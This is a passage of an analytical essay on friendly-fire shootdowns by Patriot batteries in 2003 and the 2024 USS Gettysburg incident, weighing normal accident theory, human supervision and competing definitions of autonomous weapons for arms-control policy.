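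Inadequate training for "complex engagements" doesn't necessarily mean that crews shot at friendly aircraft, and the details are classified. But Hawley said explicitly in 2017 that incidents like those in Iraq still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Only a year earlier, Scharre, who wrote the preface to Hawley's 2017 essay, had treated the problems as corrected. The DOT&E assessment for 2015 had already suggested they weren't, though it relied on the test that ended in 2013.

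Scharre was right that a lot had changed. By Hawley's account, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had added more oversight of firing decisions. Instructors used cases like those from Iraq and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But the Army had not made the training much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. DOT&E had been asking since 2005, and was still asking in 2017, for tests during exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, the conditions in which Patriot had failed.

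Because of past fratricides, the Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode, although the system still has it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). This should prevent another launch like the one at the F/A-18. It offers less protection to an aircraft in the Tornado's position, because an operator in semi-automatic mode who trusts the software too much can still approve what it recommends. If the ban has no exceptions, the Army has also given up the one use of automatic fire that Hawley defends.

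Recent evidence on the crews is limited. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* calls prototypes of Patriot's new radar "not currently suitable" because of poor reliability and slow set-up, but it reaches no conclusion about crew training. The War Zone's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* reported in July 2025 that one battalion had been in the Middle East for nearly 500 days. Such a deployment gives crews experience, but it probably leaves little time for the difficult practice cases Hawley wanted.

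The Army also planned to merge the jobs of Patriot control-station operator and launcher operator from 1 October 2026. Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026) warned that each soldier would have to stay proficient in two complex specialities. This is a prediction rather than a test result, but the merger goes against Hawley's advice to let operators build deeper expertise in one demanding job.

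The downing of three U.S. F-15Es in Kuwait in March 2026 should not count as evidence about Patriot. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers would take to mean ground-based missiles. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* later relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down.

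### The Gettysburg shootdown

A closer parallel comes from the US Navy. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that belonged to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two airmen in the first jet ejected just before the missile reached it. The other missile passed about one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet.

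Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The IFF system had been malfunctioning for weeks, and the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. The Gettysburg's crew believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning. It did not know about the IFF fault and saw the jets on its screens as unknown contacts.

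The strike group first saw signs of serious trouble when its lawyer noticed friendly tracks where others had identified an enemy anti-ship missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. One official told investigators he wished the ships had trained together at sea for longer than two days.

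Much of this resembles Hawley's account of Patriot. The crew did not know about a fault that others had found, and they had little practice with the people around them. Automation seems to have mattered less, at least in the published findings. The Gettysburg's displays marked the jets as unknown, and people apparently decided they were missiles, whereas Patriot's software itself supplied the wrong label. The Gettysburg case is therefore better evidence that people make fatal mistakes with bad information than that automation makes them too trusting.

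The Gettysburg incident casts doubt on the idea that a larger team with more information would solve the problem. The Gettysburg is an Aegis cruiser, and its crew made their mistake in the kind of combat information centre that Hawley had compared the Army's new Fire Coordination Center to. The incident cannot show whether the Army's reforms worked, because the Navy has different crews and weapons.

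## Do the shootdowns show that autonomous weapons already exist?

Paul Scharre has written about Patriot since at least 2010, and his answer to this question has varied. That year, two Army officers argued in Armed Forces Journal that Americans would give armed robots very little freedom to make life-or-death decisions. Scharre, a former Army Ranger, replied in a letter, *Appropriate autonomy* (Armed Forces Journal, 2010). He wrote that Patriot and the Navy's Aegis had had "fully autonomous modes for decades" because a salvo of missiles could arrive faster than people could respond. He called it "factually incorrect" to suggest that the Army would not delegate such decisions to a machine, since it already had.

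In his 2016 report, however, Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". Two years later, he wrote in *Army of None* that 30 or more countries had autonomous defensive weapons.

Most of the difference between the letter and the report is in vocabulary. In the letter, "fully autonomous" meant that a system could fire without anyone's approval. By 2016 Scharre reserved the phrase for a machine whose operator cannot supervise it or step in, and he called a weapon like Patriot in automatic mode a "supervised" autonomous weapon. The figure of 30 countries refers to those with supervised weapons. Between the letter and the report, he also led the Pentagon group that wrote the US policy on autonomy in weapons, so the official US definition is partly his.

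Even in the stricter sense, "generally do not exist" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the 2016 report, which describes the Harpy, an Israeli drone that crashes into radars, as a fully autonomous munition. Scharre compares it with the HARM, an American radar-seeking missile that fighter pilots fire at a radar they already know about or suspect. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, while a Harpy can circle for over two and a half hours, looking for radars whose positions nobody knew when it took off. The Harpy is better evidence than Patriot that autonomous weapons exist, because no operator supervises its choice of target.

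The claim that autonomous weapons already exist depends on Patriot having an automatic mode, which it had before 2003, so the shootdowns aren't really needed to support it either.

### Were they "normal accidents"?

In 2016, Scharre used the case mainly to argue that such accidents are inevitable. He took the idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, author of *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that in systems with two properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, even if each is harmless by itself and the staff are competent. The first property is that the system's parts interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see at the time. The second is that the parts are "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way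 the system is built, though they can still be very rare.

The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. Another valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

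In the Tornado shootdown, Scharre counts failures in "three separate, independent systems": the software's identification of the target, the IFF, and the human in the loop. The three were probably not independent, because the missing IFF reply contributed to the classification that the crew then trusted.

This matters for how unlucky the Tornado's crew were. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each safeguard fails once in 100 times. If they are independent, all of them fail together once in a million. Now suppose that a dead transponder leads the software to the wrong label half the time, and that crews accept nine out of ten wrong labels. The chance becomes

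0.01 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.0045,

or about one in 220.

Perrow's theory is about links of this kind, so it fits the Tornado shootdown better than Scharre's own description does. But Perrow also distinguished accidents in which failures combine in unforeseen ways from those in which a part fails with familiar consequences. The Tornado shootdown looks closer to the second kind. Exercises had shown that IFF worked badly, and tests had shown that the software mislabelled tracks. Scharre himself says that the IFF failure and the operators' excessive trust were preventable, so calling the result a normal accident makes it sound less avoidable than it was.

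The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's account of accidents much better. Commanders had put the launchers on standby as an extra check, but because the system was in automatic mode, making a launcher ready was enough to fire it. Perrow had warned that safety measures can cause accidents, because each one adds a part that can interact with the others. Apparently nobody foresaw this interaction that night, and once the first launcher was ready there was almost no time to intervene.

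Critics of Perrow criticise his theory as hard to disprove. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find several small failures that nobody expected to coincide, and a long run without accidents can be attributed to luck. Some organisational researchers point instead to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complicated and fast but seldom fail badly, and attribute their safety to training and a habit of reporting mistakes. Hawley's account of Patriot's training suggests that the Army fell far short of what such practices could achieve.

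Normal accident theory is not specifically about autonomy. It also applies to systems run by people, such as the Three Mile Island power station. A Patriot battery whose soldiers approved every shot by hand would still be complex and tightly coupled, so if the shootdowns were normal accidents, that is not evidence that Patriot was an autonomous weapon.

### Did people stop two losses from becoming many?

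Scharre also draws a more hopeful lesson. He writes that "humans were in the loop for both engagements" and that, although they failed to stop the shootdowns, they prevented "mass fratricide".

The first half of this contradicts Scharre's own account of the F/A-18 shootdown, in which the battery was "in an auto-fire, not a semi-autonomous, mode". By the definitions in the same report, the human was then on the loop, not in it. The order to ready the launchers was arguably a kind of approval, though the director who gave it apparently did not know that. Scharre adds in a footnote that a semi-autonomous system requires an operator with enough information to make a real decision, "not merely pro forma approval". By that standard, it is doubtful that the system was semi-autonomous even in the Tornado shootdown.

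His argument about mass fratricide survives the slip, because it concerns what happens after the first mistake. Scharre calls the harm that a malfunctioning weapon could do before anyone corrects it its "damage potential". Put simply, if a battery has m missiles, fires r of them an hour at the wrong targets, and someone stops it after t hours, the number of wrongful launches is at most

min(m, rt).

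The worst case grows in proportion to the number of batteries running the same software. If nobody can intervene, the batteries can keep firing until they run out of ammunition. A supervisor may be unable to prevent the first launch but still be very valuable, because supervision shortens the time before someone intervenes.

Scharre thought the circumstances of the F/A-18 shootdown were too unusual to recur, but he expected those of the Tornado shootdown to recur given enough flights. He cited as evidence the Patriot radar that locked on to an F-16 soon afterwards, and training exercises in which batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft.

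Echo Battery's refusal to fire at 15 supposed missiles the day after White's death is the best evidence for his view, though he doesn't mention it. If those tracks were friendly aircraft, as Riggs's sources believed, a battery firing automatically with its launchers ready could have killed many more people than the two shootdowns did.

But Scharre exaggerates when he says that the operators quickly regained control of the system. No battery went out of control in 2003. Each shootdown involved one track, and the attempts to prevent another came mostly from commanders, who changed the rules. Their first attempt, the standby order, contributed to White's death.

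Scharre also trusts people because they differ. A software fault is present in every copy, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake. But soldiers are more likely to do so if they have had the same drills and read the same labels on the same screens. On 2 April two Patriot batteries made the same mistake within seconds of each other. Alpha Battery avoided it because its officers had time to look at the flight data.

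Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who is Scharre's favourite example of human judgment, had a reason to doubt his warning system that did not come from the system itself. In September 1983 it told him that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado were cut off from their headquarters and had very little independent reason to doubt their own system.

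Scharre prefers a design in which automation forbids some shots as well as proposing them. C-RAM, an American gun system that protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, works this way. It draws a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft it can track, and an operator checks every target before the gun fires. The design would have suited Patriot in 2003 if the batteries had known where the friendly aircraft were, but often they didn't.

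### Which definition, and which shootdown?

Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on autonomous weapons. The original version, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) reported in 2012, defined a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it could choose and attack targets without further human action. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the substance of this definition and expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

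That text may change, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed revision risked friendly fire, and asked what would prevent it. He asked about autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and software that only recommends targets, which is sensible because a person probably approved the shot at the Tornado. The update was due in early September, but the 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the latest revision, and no newer text seems to be public.

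In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley called Patriot only "near-autonomous" because its operators can still intervene. British military doctrine of 2017 used a stricter definition still, under which an autonomous system had to understand the intent behind its orders, which no air defence weapon does. The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a broader definition in its 2021 position. It counts any weapon that selects and strikes targets without human intervention after someone has switched it on, and it lists air defences among the existing examples.

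| Definition | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | Semi-autonomous use, if the crew approved the shot | Autonomous, with a supervisor |
| Red Cross (2021) | Not autonomous, if the crew approved the shot | Autonomous |
| Hawley | Near-autonomous system; a human decision to fire | Near-autonomous |
| Scharre's "fully autonomous" (2016) | No | No, because the crew could in principle abort |
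| British doctrine (2017) | No | No |

For the Tornado, the answer depends mainly on whether a soldier authorised the launch. If the battery was firing automatically, the top two entries in that column would change. For the F/A-18, most accounts agree that the battery fired by itself when its launchers became ready, and the disagreement is about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

The American definition covers what a weapon *can* do, so a Patriot system counts as autonomous even when its crew approve every shot. Under that definition, it would be true but misleading to say that an autonomous weapon shot down the Tornado, because the capacity that makes the system autonomous played no part.

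Hawley and the Pentagon agree that Patriot can fire without approval and that its operators can stop it. The Pentagon counts such a system as autonomous, but Hawley doesn't, because its operators supervise it. It is harder to say whether they had a real chance to intervene, given how quickly the missiles reached White's jet. If supervision requires a realistic chance to stop the shot, and the operators had none, Patriot was autonomous that night even by Hawley's standard.

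Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in July 2026 that writers routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons. The two Patriot shootdowns, which people usually cite as a pair, show why this confusion causes trouble.

### Should rules on autonomous weapons cover air defences?

Many campaigners and governments have preferred to leave systems like Patriot out. *Losing Humanity*, the 2012 Human Rights Watch report that helped start the campaign for a ban, treated automatic air defences as precursors of the weapons it wanted to prohibit. They have decent reasons for this. Such systems mostly shoot at missiles and shells instead of people. They usually stay near the troops or towns they protect, and someone can switch them off. Against a large salvo there may be no alternative, so a treaty that banned them would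 lead to more deaths, and few military powers would sign it. In his 2010 letter, Scharre similarly suggested allowing full autonomy for defence but requiring human authorisation for each target in an attack.

The shootdowns expose a weakness in this position. A system that "only fires at missiles" can fire at anything its software labels a missile, and the software had labelled both jets as missiles.

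The international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts object more fundamentally in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), which uses Patriot among its cases. They argue that militaries have automated air defence step by step over decades, that operators now often have only a nominal role, and that this has come to be accepted as normal. They warn that if diplomats exempt these systems as old and familiar, their weak human control will become the accepted standard for newer weapons. In their view, meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's output.

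The 2003 cases strongly support this argument, since neither the director on 2 April nor the crew that shot down the Tornado met all of these conditions. Still, a study of disasters will tend to make human control look less meaningful than it is, because nobody holds an inquiry when a crew is right to hold fire, as Alpha Battery was.

Turning their argument into a definition of autonomous weapons would also be a mistake. If every weapon with an inattentive crew were autonomous, the same Patriot battery could become autonomous when a less attentive crew took over. The argument is much stronger as a standard for how militaries should use weapons, whatever the weapons are called.

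In November 2026 governments at the UN talks in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Whether the rules would cover existing air defences is apparently unsettled, and the Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition of such weapons. A 2025 working text from the talks described them as able to identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. Read literally, that includes Patriot in automatic mode. Inclusion would not mean a ban, however. Many states favour prohibiting weapons that people cannot control and regulating the rest, which would most likely limit where, when and against what Patriot crews may let the system fire by itself.

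### Kuwait, March 2026

Three American F-15Es were lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, while flying in the war with Iran. All six airmen survived. CENTCOM referred to "Kuwaiti air defenses" in its statement but said the cause was under investigation. Early rumours suggested that a Patriot was involved.

Within about two days, the Wall Street Journal reported that a piloted Kuwaiti F/A-18 was involved. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) said that this report painted "a completely different picture" from the official statement. The two accounts may be compatible, though, since a fighter defending Kuwait's airspace is part of its air defences.

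New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) appeared on 5 March, after the Journal's report. It mentions that report but sets it aside because the "general consensus" pointed to a Patriot. It then discusses the two shootdowns of 2003 and a dispute between the defence secretary and the AI company Anthropic over fully automated weapons. The article concedes that the cause might have been software, human error or both, although its headline is less cautious.

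Further evidence soon made Patriot an even less likely cause. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, described an apparently genuine video of a fighter attacking at close range, probably with a heat-seeking missile. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that one accidental launch was conceivable but three were not. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relayed reports that a single Kuwaiti jet had fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

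No official finding on the cause appears to have followed. On 6 December, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) still listed the three jets only as friendly-fire losses. It also reported that an American F-16 had gone down two days earlier after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to Central Command's preliminary assessment.

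If the press reports are right, the Kuwaiti case has little to do with autonomous weapons. It resembles a 1994 accident that Newdick recalls, in which two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. The pilots had flown close enough to identify the helicopters by eye.
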